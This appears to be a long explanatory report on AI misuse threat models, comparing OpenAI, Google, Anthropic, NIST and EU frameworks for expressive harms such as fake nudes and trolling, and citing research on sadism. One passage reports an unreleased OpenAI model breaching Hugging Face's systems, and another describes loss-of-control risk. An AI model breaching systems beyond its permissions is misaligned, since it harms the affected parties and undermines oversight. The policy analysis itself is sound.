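# Misuse threat models for expressive and sadistic harms that bring the offender no money

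## What is a misuse threat model, and what makes a harm expressive?

A misuse threat model describes who might use an AI system to cause harm on purpose, what steps they would take, how the system would help them, and what harm would result. AI companies and government institutes write these models to decide which dangers to test for and which safeguards to build. The standard examples involve someone who wants a weapon, a way into a computer network, or money. But many people harass strangers or humiliate classmates without earning anything from it, and a threat model that suits the standard examples may fit them badly.

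In two made-up cases, the offender uses AI to fake a real person without consent, but almost everything else about the cases is different. In the first, a fraudster clones a company director's voice from a few recordings and phones the accounts department to ask for an urgent bank transfer. In the second, a fifteen-year-old pupil takes a classmate's photo from her social media page and puts it through a nudify tool (an app, site or bot that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude). He posts the result in a group chat because he thinks his friends will find it funny.

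### The four parts of a threat model

In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for companies that build large general-purpose models, a threat model goes by the name "threat profile" and has four parts. Developers should write down the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how far the model's capabilities matter to each task, and the harm itself. They should do this before they train the model. Here is how the two cases look in that form:

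| Part | The cloned voice | The fake nude |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An adult who wants money and will prepare for it | A pupil with no special skill and a free evening |
| Chain of tasks | Pick a company, learn who can approve payments, find recordings, clone the voice, make the call, answer awkward questions, move the money before the bank freezes it | Find a photo, upload it, post the result |
| What the AI system contributes | A convincing voice, which is one task out of many | The image, which is nearly the whole job |
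| Harm | A company loses money | A girl's classmates see her humiliated, and she cannot call the copies back |

The second row matters because a model is only one element of misuse risk, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns developers. The Institute points out that harm often takes many steps, and the model may help with only a few of them. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and controls on those materials may do more to prevent an attack than anything the developer does. This is reassuring for weapons but not very reassuring for the fake nude, which takes only three steps. The pupil already had the photo and the group chat, so no hard step remains once a tool makes the image.

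A single capability can also require several threat models. The institute's example is the automated search for software flaws, which a criminal gang and a government would use in different ways. Similarly, a blackmailer and a bored teenager might give an image generator much the same request for different reasons.

The institute did not forget about this kind of abuse. The draft covers intimate imagery made without consent and sexual images of children, and treats both as current harms rather than future ones. So if there is a difficulty, it lies in how people measure the harm.

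### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to cause a harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety researchers should measure uplift directly, with human participants, and compare people who have the model with people who have only conventional tools such as search engines, public documents and ordinary software.

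They criticize red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce something harmful, because it usually stops as soon as the harmful text appears. Nobody checks whether a person could use the text or could have found the same information with a web search. A model that repeats a fact found in every chemistry library has produced dangerous content in some sense, but it has hardly made anyone more dangerous. Measuring uplift is meant to identify the cases that matter, and for weapons it seems clearly better than counting harmful outputs.

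Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already allow. It differs slightly from uplift, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Uplift concerns what a person is able to do, while risk, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute defines it, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A model can therefore add risk without making anybody more able, for instance by making an act so cheap and quick that many more people do it. The institute advises developers assessing risk to consider whether a model could raise the scale or frequency of harmful activity or lower its cost, as well as how many malicious actors there may be and how willing they are to act.

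Before nudify tools existed, the pupil might have been able to fake the picture with photo-editing software and a few weekends of practice. He probably wouldn't have done it, since the joke wasn't worth that much time. On this account, the tool mostly reduced the effort required.

The answer also depends on the baseline. A nudify tool gives the pupil a great deal of uplift compared with photo-editing software, but a new image generator that can do the same thing gives him close to none compared with the nudify tools already online. The harm to his classmate is the same whichever baseline is used. Marginal measures generally work this way, because a harmful tool becomes part of the baseline once it is common, and the next tool then looks harmless by comparison. That may be the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to release one more model, but it doesn't measure how much harm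 AI is doing altogether.

### Instrumental and expressive acts

Psychologists have long distinguished between motives like the fraudster's and the pupil's. In 1964 Seymour Feshbach divided aggression according to what the aggressor gets from it. *Exploration of Crime-Scene Characteristics in Juvenile Homicide* (Gerard, Whitfield and Browne, 2017) summarises the two forms. Hostile or expressive aggression is an emotional response intended to hurt someone. In instrumental aggression, the aggressor uses force against a person who stands in the way of a goal.

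Criminologists soon took up the idea. Thomas and Williams, in *Deterrence of Crime*, a monograph from the 1970s, credit William Chambliss with bringing it into the study of punishment in 1967. Chambliss called an offence instrumental if it is mainly a means to an end, as most property crime is, and expressive if it is an end in itself, as "crimes of passion" often are. He wanted to predict which offenders the threat of punishment would deter. To test a version of his idea, Thomas and Williams asked 100 undergraduates and some of their colleagues to rate how expressive six serious offences were, from homicide to burglary. This gives a workable ranking, but it classifies offences rather than offenders, so a burglar who breaks in to frighten a former girlfriend counts the same as one who breaks in to steal her television. Classifying AI misuse this way would create the same problem, because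 people can make deepfakes for different reasons.

For AI misuse, Chambliss's version is the more useful starting point. An instrumental harm is a means to something else, such as money, a secret or a political result. An expressive harm is one whose reward lies in the act or its audience, such as amusement, dominance, status or the venting of anger. The fraudster would be happy to get the money without upsetting anyone at the company, while the pupil gets nothing unless somebody looks at the picture.

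Feshbach's hostile category fits the pupil less well. *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002), a review of the psychological research, describes the traditional picture of hostile aggression as impulsive, angry and provoked, and of instrumental aggression as planned. The pupil was neither angry nor provoked, and he planned a little, but not for gain. To handle cases that mix features of both types, the review separates a person's immediate goal from the ultimate one. Robbery and assault both involve an immediate intention to harm the victim, but the robber ultimately wants profit, whereas the attacker ultimately wants the harm. On this view, planning doesn't determine which type an act belongs to, so a carefully prepared act can still be expressive.

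Anderson and Bushman count behaviour as aggression only if the person means to cause harm and believes that the target would want to avoid it. A boy who honestly thought the picture was just a joke might not qualify, but his classmate is harmed either way. A threat model still has to include the boy, because threat modelling starts from the harm and works back to whoever might cause it.

In *Expressiveness and Instrumentality of Crime Scene Behavior in Spanish Homicides*, Pecino-Latorre, Pérez-Fuentes and colleagues (2019) draw the boundary differently. They count sexual gratification and power, along with money, among the benefits that make aggression instrumental. By that rule, an offender who wants to dominate somebody is in the same category as a robber. The dispute is partly about words, but grouping dominance and status with the expressive rewards has a practical basis. A bank can sometimes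 freeze a transfer before the fraudster collects it, whereas the pupil gets his reward as soon as his friends react, which leaves no later chance to block it.

Lawyers use "expressive harm" in a different sense, to mean the harm that an act or a law does through the message it sends. If a town assigned two ethnic groups to separate but equally good swimming pools, the rule would still publicly mark one group as unfit company for the other. American legal scholars have argued in these terms about voting districts that follow racial lines. Harm in this sense depends on the public meaning of the act, whatever its author hoped to gain. A fake nude passed round a school may well also do this kind of harm to girls who never appear in it, but the pupil's act is expressive in the criminological sense for a different reason.

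### Why expressive does not mean sadistic

Most expressive motives are more ordinary than enjoyment of hurting people. A man who posts his former partner's private photos may be furious with her, and the pupil may be bored or eager for his friends' approval. A sadistic harm is an expressive harm in which the offender enjoys the victim's suffering itself. One rough test is whether the offender would be disappointed if the victim didn't suffer. The pupil might not be, since his friends would laugh whether or not his victim ever found out. Someone who pressures a stranger into cutting herself on camera, and wants to watch, would clearly be disappointed.

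Feshbach may already have had something like this in mind. The aggression researcher J. Martin Ramirez reads the 1964 distinction differently from the homicide researchers. In his reading, it separates an expressive "drive to hit", which presumably follows a frustration, from a learned drive to hurt somebody, and it doesn't involve money. If Ramirez is right, the familiar split between hostile and instrumental aggression combines lashing out with wanting another person to be in pain, which Feshbach kept separate.

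More recent work on violence draws a similar distinction. The background to *Relations among appetitive aggression, post-traumatic stress and motives for demobilization*, a study of former Colombian combatants, contrasts reactive aggression with "appetitive" aggression. Reactive aggression is a response to a threat, and the aggressor is struggling to end a highly aroused and unpleasant state. Appetitive aggression is a response to neither danger nor the prospect of resources or status, and researchers proposed the category after observing human cruelty that older ones did not explain. Ex-combatants differ greatly from teenagers with phones, so the study can't show how common sadism is online. But the distinction matters for a threat model because it suggests that a person with an appetite for cruelty has less reason to stop than an angry person, who may stop once the bad feeling does.

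### When motives mix

Real offenders often have more than one motive, and homicide research gives some idea of how often. Gerard and colleagues report a study by Gabrielle Salfati that sorted 247 solved British killings by what the offender did at the scene. It classed 38% as expressive, 24% as instrumental, and 30% as hybrids, with equal numbers of expressive and instrumental features. The other 8% fitted none of these categories. Gerard and colleagues also cite two researchers who found a similar mix in Belgium, and whose explanation is that a crime can begin as a theft and turn expressive when the victim resists.

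The percentages depend heavily on the method, though. Pecino-Latorre and colleagues put almost 95% of 448 Spanish homicides in expressive types. Spanish killers may differ from British ones, but the Spanish researchers also assigned every case to the type it matched best, whereas Salfati kept a separate class for hybrids. Both studies also inferred motive from traces at the scene. So it would be unwise to apply either percentage to online abuse, or to trust any figure for the "expressive share" of AI misuse without knowing how the cases were counted.

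An offender can have both financial and expressive motives. In sextortion, an offender threatens to release sexual images of someone unless they pay, send more images or perform other acts. He may want the money and also enjoy hearing the victim beg. If he continues after the victim has paid, money is probably not his only motive.

People involved in the same harm can also have different motives. The company behind a nudify tool may charge for each picture, so it profits without ever meeting the victim, while the pupil who pays for the picture has no financial motive. A threat model that includes only one actor will get one of these motives wrong. The two also need different responses, because cutting off card payments might put the company out of business but would not address what the pupil wanted.

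### What a test of ability can see

Much of the thinking about misuse starts by asking whether a model makes a person more able to cause harm. This is a good question when a lack of skill is what stops a malicious person, as it often is with weapons. There is also a reasonable argument for asking it about every kind of harm. If almost anyone can already commit a harm, the argument goes, a new model adds little to it, and developers should spend their limited testing time on harms where they can make a difference.

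The argument assumes that people are held back mainly by a lack of ability. That can hardly be true of humiliating a classmate, because nearly every pupil has always been able to do it by spreading a rumour. Most presumably don't because of some mixture of effort, shame, fear of getting caught and never having thought of it. An AI system could weaken any of these without changing what pupils are able to do, so a test for new ability could miss harms that almost anyone can already commit.

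## What do AI developers' and governments' misuse frameworks assume about attackers?

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test their models for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So the choices a few companies made about which attackers to plan for now matter well beyond those companies.

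Misuse frameworks from AI developers and governments usually assume an attacker who wants to cause enormous damage but lacks the skill or resources to do it alone. That describes someone trying to make a nerve agent, but not a pupil who posts a fake nude of a classmate to make his friends laugh. A United States government draft covers a wider range of attackers and motives, although its most detailed guidance is still about weapons and hacking.

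### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about what qualifies a danger for this kind of attention. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released this second version in April 2025. It concerns "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely when the risk it creates meets five criteria:

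- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or borrow tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, existing tools could not bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline.
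- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Three areas met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

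The thresholds describe attackers' abilities in some detail. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps "novices", people with a basic technical background in the subject, to create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known pathogens. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

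None of these thresholds covers the attacker's motive. OpenAI assumes that someone is willing to carry out the attack, which is sensible when one attack could kill thousands, because even a handful of willing people would be too many. For harms such as humiliating classmates, the number of willing people may vary more than any other factor. A company that treats willingness as fixed will overlook people who become willing because the act has become easy and amusing.

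OpenAI's testing methods are also suited to assessing a determined attacker. The company tests versions of its models that hardly ever refuse, with the best software tools available, to approximate the most that an adversary could extract. That's the right test for the risk from someone prepared to spend months getting round the safeguards, but it's less useful for judging the risk from a boy with a free evening, who might lose interest the first time a model refused.

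Monitoring has a similar limitation. To argue that a model is safe enough, OpenAI can show that it can catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". A weapons plot may take weeks, which leaves time to notice it. But the pupil may have shared the picture in the group chat before anybody reviews the account.

### The fake nude under the five criteria

The severity criterion excludes the fake nude. The classmate may suffer badly, perhaps for years, but she is one person, and OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people dead or gravely injured. The framework has no lower tier that would cover her. Its "Research Categories" are for capabilities that don't meet all five criteria, but these too must have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm.

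OpenAI's plausibility criterion partly depends on severity. It requires a plausible path to a *severe* harm, so a case that fails on severity tends to fail on plausibility too, even though image tools can clearly produce fake nudes. The path must also run through frontier AI. A nudify tool may well use a small, older model, in which case even a perfect assessment of OpenAI's newest system would have little bearing on the tool the pupil uses.

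Testers could measure the capability fairly easily by giving a model photographs of consenting adults and counting how often it produced a convincing nude. But the count might not closely track the harm. Once nearly every tool can make a convincing picture, the scores stop changing, while the number of victims can still rise because the tools have become cheaper or more popular.

Fake nudes may or may not count as "net new". An app called DeepNude was already making them from photos of clothed women in 2019, so on a strict reading the outcome was possible with the tools of 2021. But OpenAI's wording also covers the scale, the cost and the type of attacker. If newer tools let a fifteen-year-old make in seconds, for free, what only a paying customer or a skilled hobbyist could make in 2021, there is a reasonable case that the outcome is new in OpenAI's sense. The argument against is that what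 happens to the victim is much the same as before.

Because OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline when deciding what to track, a new tool can't look harmless just because similar ones are already common. But other developers' releases can still affect how much protection the company decides a model needs. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says publicly that it is doing so, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

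A fake nude probably meets OpenAI's last criterion, which requires only that the harm be immediate or beyond repair. The harm is arguably both, since the victim feels humiliated as soon as she learns of the picture, and although websites can remove copies, nobody can be sure of finding them all. Severity is therefore the main obstacle to including fake nudes on the list.

### Could many small harms count as one severe harm?

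A tool that can make one fake nude can make a great many, so it seems odd to judge it by a single picture. OpenAI's definition doesn't explicitly require the deaths, injuries or losses to all come from one event. The company already considers volume in cybersecurity, where one reason for its High threshold is that a model might greatly increase the number of attacks of existing kinds. Similarly, it worries about chemical and biological attacks becoming more frequent as well as larger.

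Suppose, for illustration, that people used AI to make sexual fakes of a million victims in a year. If one victim in 500 suffered a grave injury, for instance in a suicide attempt, that would be 2,000 people, enough to count as "thousands". If each victim also lost $5,000 through therapy, missed work or a change of school, the total would be $5 billion, at most a fortieth of "hundreds of billions". The abuse would therefore meet the threshold for injuries but not the one for financial losses. The number of grave injuries would depend heavily on whether serious psychological damage counts as one, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

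Sums like these need care, because over enough years and users almost any nuisance adds up to something terrible, and a threshold that spam could cross would be useless. Anyone doing the sum would have to choose a time period, subtract the abuse that would have happened anyway, and decide how much of the remainder to attribute to one company's model. This is difficult but doesn't seem impossible, and refusing to add up the harms means treating their total as zero.

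A better argument for treating the two kinds of harm differently is that developers have more chance to learn from early cases of one than of the other. If a model helps to start a pandemic, its developer can't wait for the first few cases and then adjust. With a million separate acts of abuse, the developer can in principle notice the first hundred and change the product. OpenAI makes the related point that past experience tells a company a lot about existing risks, but new ones may need safeguards before any harm has occurred. This suggests that a capability threshold is a poor tool for fake nudes. Learning from early cases also requires someone to count them, and the earliest victims are harmed before the product changes.

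### What OpenAI changed later

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the first document's, and the risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of property damage or losses.

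But the deaths or losses must arise "from a single incident". A million fake nudes posted by a million people are not a single incident in any ordinary sense, so adding up small harms to reach the threshold is harder than under the older definition, even though the numbers are lower. OpenAI introduces these figures with the word "including", so other harms might also count as severe. Still, the document covers only four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

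Loss of control includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The framework therefore covers extortion only when a model carries it out autonomously. A man who uses a chatbot to write threats to a teenager falls outside it, even though the teenager may receive the same messages.

Harmful manipulation comes closer to expressive abuse. OpenAI describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, which seems to cover pressuring a child into hurting herself. But OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion or democracy. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory. It has set tiers of dangerous capability for the other three categories but not for manipulation, and it thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

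OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned it instead to OpenAI's rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Thirteen months later, a similar category returned in a document written with regulators in mind. Apparently a law can lead a company to include a kind of harm that its own criteria exclude, which is relevant to sexual deepfakes too.

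The newer document did not replace the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the newer document. A larger revision began that August, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and another model, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

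OpenAI's stated reasons for this did not concern harassment or lesser harms. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans for closer monitoring of models, stronger evidence that they behave as intended, and tighter security around research. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

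### Google, Anthropic and the European Union

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has much the same structure. For misuse, it defines a "Critical Capability Level" for each of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm. Google doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars. At least for weapons, it assumes that attackers have low to medium resources and could do more damage with the model's help.

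Google's framework treats the risk from a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable, because such a model shouldn't have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to a dangerous scenario. This is a sensible inference for nerve agents, since a model that can't help with the chemistry doesn't add much to the danger. Google doesn't extend the inference to risks such as harassment, which it leaves to other safety practices. It would be a bad inference there, because even a weak model can write a hundred insulting messages or produce a crude fake.

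Google's framework can take people's willingness to misuse a model into account only after the model has reached one of the levels. Google may then consider how often related incidents have happened, how bad they were and how likely people are to attempt misuse, and strengthen or relax the safeguards accordingly. The framework therefore doesn't reach this step for a harm that everyone can already commit and many people want to commit, unless that harm first qualifies as a dangerous capability.

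Google's baseline would support the case for tracking fake nudes more strongly than OpenAI's, because Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. DeepNude, which appeared in 2019, was itself generative AI, so it wouldn't count against the claim that today's nudify tools add something new. The choice of baseline date or technology can therefore decide whether a harm looks new, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

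In April 2026 Google also added "Tracked Capability Levels", which concern harm that is significant but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a Google DeepMind post updated that month, says they are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. So far, CBRN weapons are the only misuse risk with such a level. Google has accepted that a harm can deserve a formal threshold without being catastrophic, and has applied the idea first to smaller attacks with the same weapons. It says it may add levels for other risks, so a level for large-scale sexual abuse would be consistent with the design.

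Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI systems, which is a narrower scope still. The current version, in effect since July, relies on written risk reports and has provisions for outside reviewers to examine them. Even with good reviewers, a report on catastrophic risk would not obviously cover the humiliation of one girl.

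The EU's code of practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act, singles out the same four risks as OpenAI's newer document. The Act's concept of systemic risk is broader. It covers foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and developers are supposed to look for risks beyond the four. Privacy and dignity are fundamental rights in EU law, so a developer could well treat mass-produced sexual deepfakes as a systemic risk. The case would depend on how widely the abuse spreads and would not require proof of fifty deaths.

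### Where motive comes in

Some safety frameworks take motive into account, so the complaint that they cover only ability is partly wrong. Even OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, meaning an argument that the people who can use a model won't use it for severe harm, which is a claim about their intentions. The best counterexample is NIST AI 800-1, the misuse guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

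The institute says that misuse risk depends partly on the motivations, resources and constraints of malicious actors, so its advice on assessing risk covers their willingness, numbers and costs as well as their ability. This advice would work rather well for fake nudes. A developer could conclude that making them takes little skill, that many teenagers might find it funny, and that a free tool would remove most of the remaining effort.

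The institute never works through such a case. Its guidance covers intimate images made without consent, but its examples of possible threat profiles are CBRN weapons and automated cyberattacks. The two appendices on particular dangers cover chemical and biological misuse and cyber misuse. A developer who wanted to assess sexual deepfakes would have the right questions but no worked example to follow, and might reasonably start with the dangers the institute covers in more detail.

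Part of the explanation may be practical. The institute warns that imitating attackers realistically can be too dangerous or unethical, and gives generating non-consensual intimate imagery and making a volatile substance as examples. Workarounds such as testing with consenting adults don't reproduce the relationship between a pupil and a classmate. The institute's advice on testing safeguards is also easier to apply when the attacker being imitated is skilled. It tells developers to compare their testers' expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker, and to make allowances if the testers have less. It is much less clear how professional testers should imitate boredom or the wish to impress friends.

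The guidance was voluntary. This version, the second public draft, came out in January 2025 and relied partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked the same month. Later that year the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. So the draft is better evidence of what government experts thought a good assessment should include than of what any company has to do.

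### The case for a high bar

The exclusion of fake nudes seems deliberate. In the footnote that defines severe harm, OpenAI explains that it purposely chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It adds that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the bar. Google likewise describes its framework as one part of a larger set of practices.

The events of August 2026 show how much time and computing power this kind of attention takes. After the Hugging Face breach and the first evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring would require roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used. No company could respond like this to every way of misusing a model. If one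 tried, its staff would probably come to treat the alarms as routine, which would do the most harm when an alarm signaled one of the dangers it was built to detect.

Harms outside the framework can also be treated more strictly. OpenAI's threshold system requires special safeguards only once a model is capable enough. But a company can ban sexual images of real people from the first day, however limited the model is, and close the account of anyone who tries to make them. An effective ban would help the pupil's classmate more than a capability report confirming that the model can produce such images.

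Another worry is that "AI safety" could undergo what the psychologist Nick Haslam named "concept creep", in which ideas of harm, such as trauma or bullying, gradually come to include milder and different cases. If the term covers engineered pandemics, sexual abuse and rude jokes, calling a model unsafe tells the public very little. People who dislike content moderation might also start to oppose testing models for biological risks, because both would be called "safety".

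This objection is stronger against making every harm grounds for stopping a company's research than against including sexual abuse in the meaning of "safety". Parents and police officers used the word for protecting children from abuse long before anyone applied it to frontier models, so developers arguably narrowed its meaning. The government's draft covered both nerve agents and intimate images without suggesting that they were equally bad, and it recommended making safeguards proportionate to the risk.

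### What deaths and dollars don't count

Some critics think the list is too narrow even for the dangers it was designed to catch. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key areas of risk in the second version, leaving a framework that covers only named, measurable threats meeting all five criteria. The blogger also acknowledged that other developers shared several of these faults. The objection was not about sexual abuse in particular, but it is relevant because a harm that fails even one criterion is excluded.

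When abuse of women and girls fails a framework's criteria, the criterion it fails is nearly always severity, which is measured in deaths and economic damage. Sexual deepfakes mostly depict women and girls, and their usual effects are humiliation, fear, and withdrawal from school, work or public life. Death counts exclude these effects, and estimates of economic damage include few of them. A company can therefore choose a measure that looks neutral and, without intending to, hardly capture a harm done mainly to one sex.

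The bar excludes nearly every individual case, including an ordinary murder, a bank fraud or a campaign of racist abuse, so at that level it doesn't single out women. That defence is less convincing when there are many cases. A million frauds of $200,000 each come to $200 billion, which would meet OpenAI's economic bar if the company allowed the addition, but a million humiliations have no definite total in dollars or deaths. Instrumental harm often leaves a loss that someone can add up, because the offender wanted something with a price. The pupil wanted a laugh, and his classmate lost nothing that has a price.

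The defence also relies on those other safeguards being good, which outsiders have less evidence to judge. For a tracked danger, OpenAI commits to a threat model reviewed and approved by a committee of its leaders, a report on what the model can do, a report on the safeguards if the model crosses a threshold, and some public disclosure of the results. OpenAI makes no such commitments in the framework for the harms it leaves out. It may well work hard on them, but it names no level of sexual abuse at which it would delay a release.

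A company could stop development only for catastrophic risks and still report better on lesser harms. For sexual deepfakes, it could record who is likely to make them with its tools, how many people that might be, and what has happened since the last release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended much of this in 2025, including a documented risk assessment for every threat profile and a comparison of earlier predictions with what earlier models had actually done.

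## Why do people harass, troll and humiliate others for no money?

The number of people who would use an AI model to hurt someone for no money depends on why people do such things. Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that a small number of people enjoy others' pain and look for ways to cause it. The other is that many fairly ordinary people will hurt somebody if they are in a bad mood, if nobody can identify them, or if their friends will laugh.

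There is good evidence for both. Cruel people troll more than others do, but they are probably a minority of those who troll, at least for the milder kinds of abuse. This matters because a tool that makes abuse easier could quickly increase the number of ordinary people who join in, while the number of cruel people probably changes slowly.

### Killing bugs and blasting strangers with noise

The word "sadism" usually suggests sexual fetishes or violent crime. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) looked for a milder form in ordinary students and checked whether it predicted both their behavior and their questionnaire answers. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for difficult jobs, then had each choose one of four: killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain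 of ice water.

The bugs were three woodlice in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A student who chose to kill them had to drop them into a modified coffee grinder, which made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept them unharmed. About 27% of the students chose to kill, and another 27% chose to help. The students had also rated statements such as "Hurting people is exciting", which gave each of them a sadism score. A student who scored one standard deviation above average, which usually means higher than about five students in six, had roughly twice the average student's odds of choosing to kill. Among high scorers, those who chose to kill reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't, but there was no such difference among low scorers.

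This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The link between sadism and killing was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for gender and fear of bugs. More than half the students chose to kill or to help, so the choice can hardly be a sign of unusual cruelty. The task also involved woodlice, so it may not show how the students would treat people.

In the second experiment, another 71 students competed to press a button faster than a made-up opponent who was supposedly in the next room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with loud noise. The opponent always chose not to, so the students had nothing to avenge. Some students could send a blast right away, while others first had to count how often a letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense.

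The researchers compared sadism with three other unpleasant traits, called the "Dark Triad": psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation). The figures in parentheses below are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. When giving blasts took no work, people who scored higher on sadism (.57), psychopathy (.62) and narcissism (.39) tended to give stronger ones. When the blasts took work, only sadism clearly predicted who would give them (.40).

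Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists will work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. But only 39 students had to work for that chance, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after controlling for the other traits. The finding on psychopathy may matter more for AI misuse, because its correlation fell from .62 to .22 when hurting someone became tedious. If that pattern is real, a boring task deters people who would happily hurt a stranger if it took no effort, and a tool that does the task for them removes that deterrent. With groups this small, though, the drop could be due to chance.

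### Trolls who enjoy it

Trolling means provoking or upsetting strangers online for amusement, so it might appeal to everyday sadists. Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus (2014), in *Trolls just want to have fun*, ran two online studies with 1,215 people in total. In the first, 418 Americans said what they most enjoyed doing when they commented on websites. Trolling was the favourite activity of 5.6% of them, or nearly one in ten of those who commented at all, and this group had the highest scores for sadism and for the Dark Triad.

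In the second study, 797 people rated four statements about trolling, including "I have sent people to shock websites for the lulz" ("lulz" is slang for laughs at somebody's expense). Sadism correlated at .68 with these ratings, compared with .55 for psychopathy, .34 for Machiavellianism and .18 for narcissism. Sadists didn't particularly enjoy chatting or debating online, so a general liking for commenting doesn't explain the result. Enjoyment of trolling statistically explained a good part of the link between sadism and trolling, which fits the idea that sadists troll because it gives them pleasure.

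A correlation of .68 is very high for personality research, and the questionnaires may have inflated it. One statement on the sadism scale, "I enjoy making jokes at the expense of others", comes close to describing trolling itself. Some people are also more willing than others to admit to nasty behaviour, which would raise their scores on both scales. When Buckels and colleagues dropped the trolling statements that mention enjoyment, sadism and trolling were still correlated, but only two trolling statements were left.

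Later research found a weaker but still substantial link. *Relationship Between Online Trolling and Dark Tetrad Personality Traits* (Hidalgo-Fuentes, González-Pérez and Martínez-Álvarez, 2025) combined 24 articles, including the 2014 surveys, covering 14,044 people in 11 countries. The average correlation with trolling was .49 for sadism, .43 for psychopathy, .31 for Machiavellianism and .20 for narcissism. The choice of questionnaire explains part of the difference from 2014. Studies that used the same sadism scale as the 2014 survey found an average correlation of .60, compared with .44 for the others.

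Sadism was the best predictor overall, but Hidalgo-Fuentes and colleagues estimated that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from .20 to .71, and they rated more than half of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Even a correlation of .49 means that sadism scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in how much people say they troll. Other factors, including errors in the questionnaires, account for the rest.

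Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own trolling. *Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?* measured people's ability to troll instead. Sadism was again the only one of the four traits that clearly predicted it, but the correlation was just .26. This suggests that the larger figures would shrink if researchers relied less on self-reports, but it doesn't refute them, because being good at trolling isn't the same as doing it often.

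### Ordinary people in a bad mood

These correlations don't rule out trolling by people who aren't especially cruel. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested whether they could induce such trolling. They paid 667 Americans to take a short quiz and then join an online discussion of a news article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 primaries. Half got a quiz that was nearly impossible in the time allowed and learned that they had done much worse than average, which put them in a bad mood. The first three comments in the discussion were hostile for half of the participants and civil for the others.

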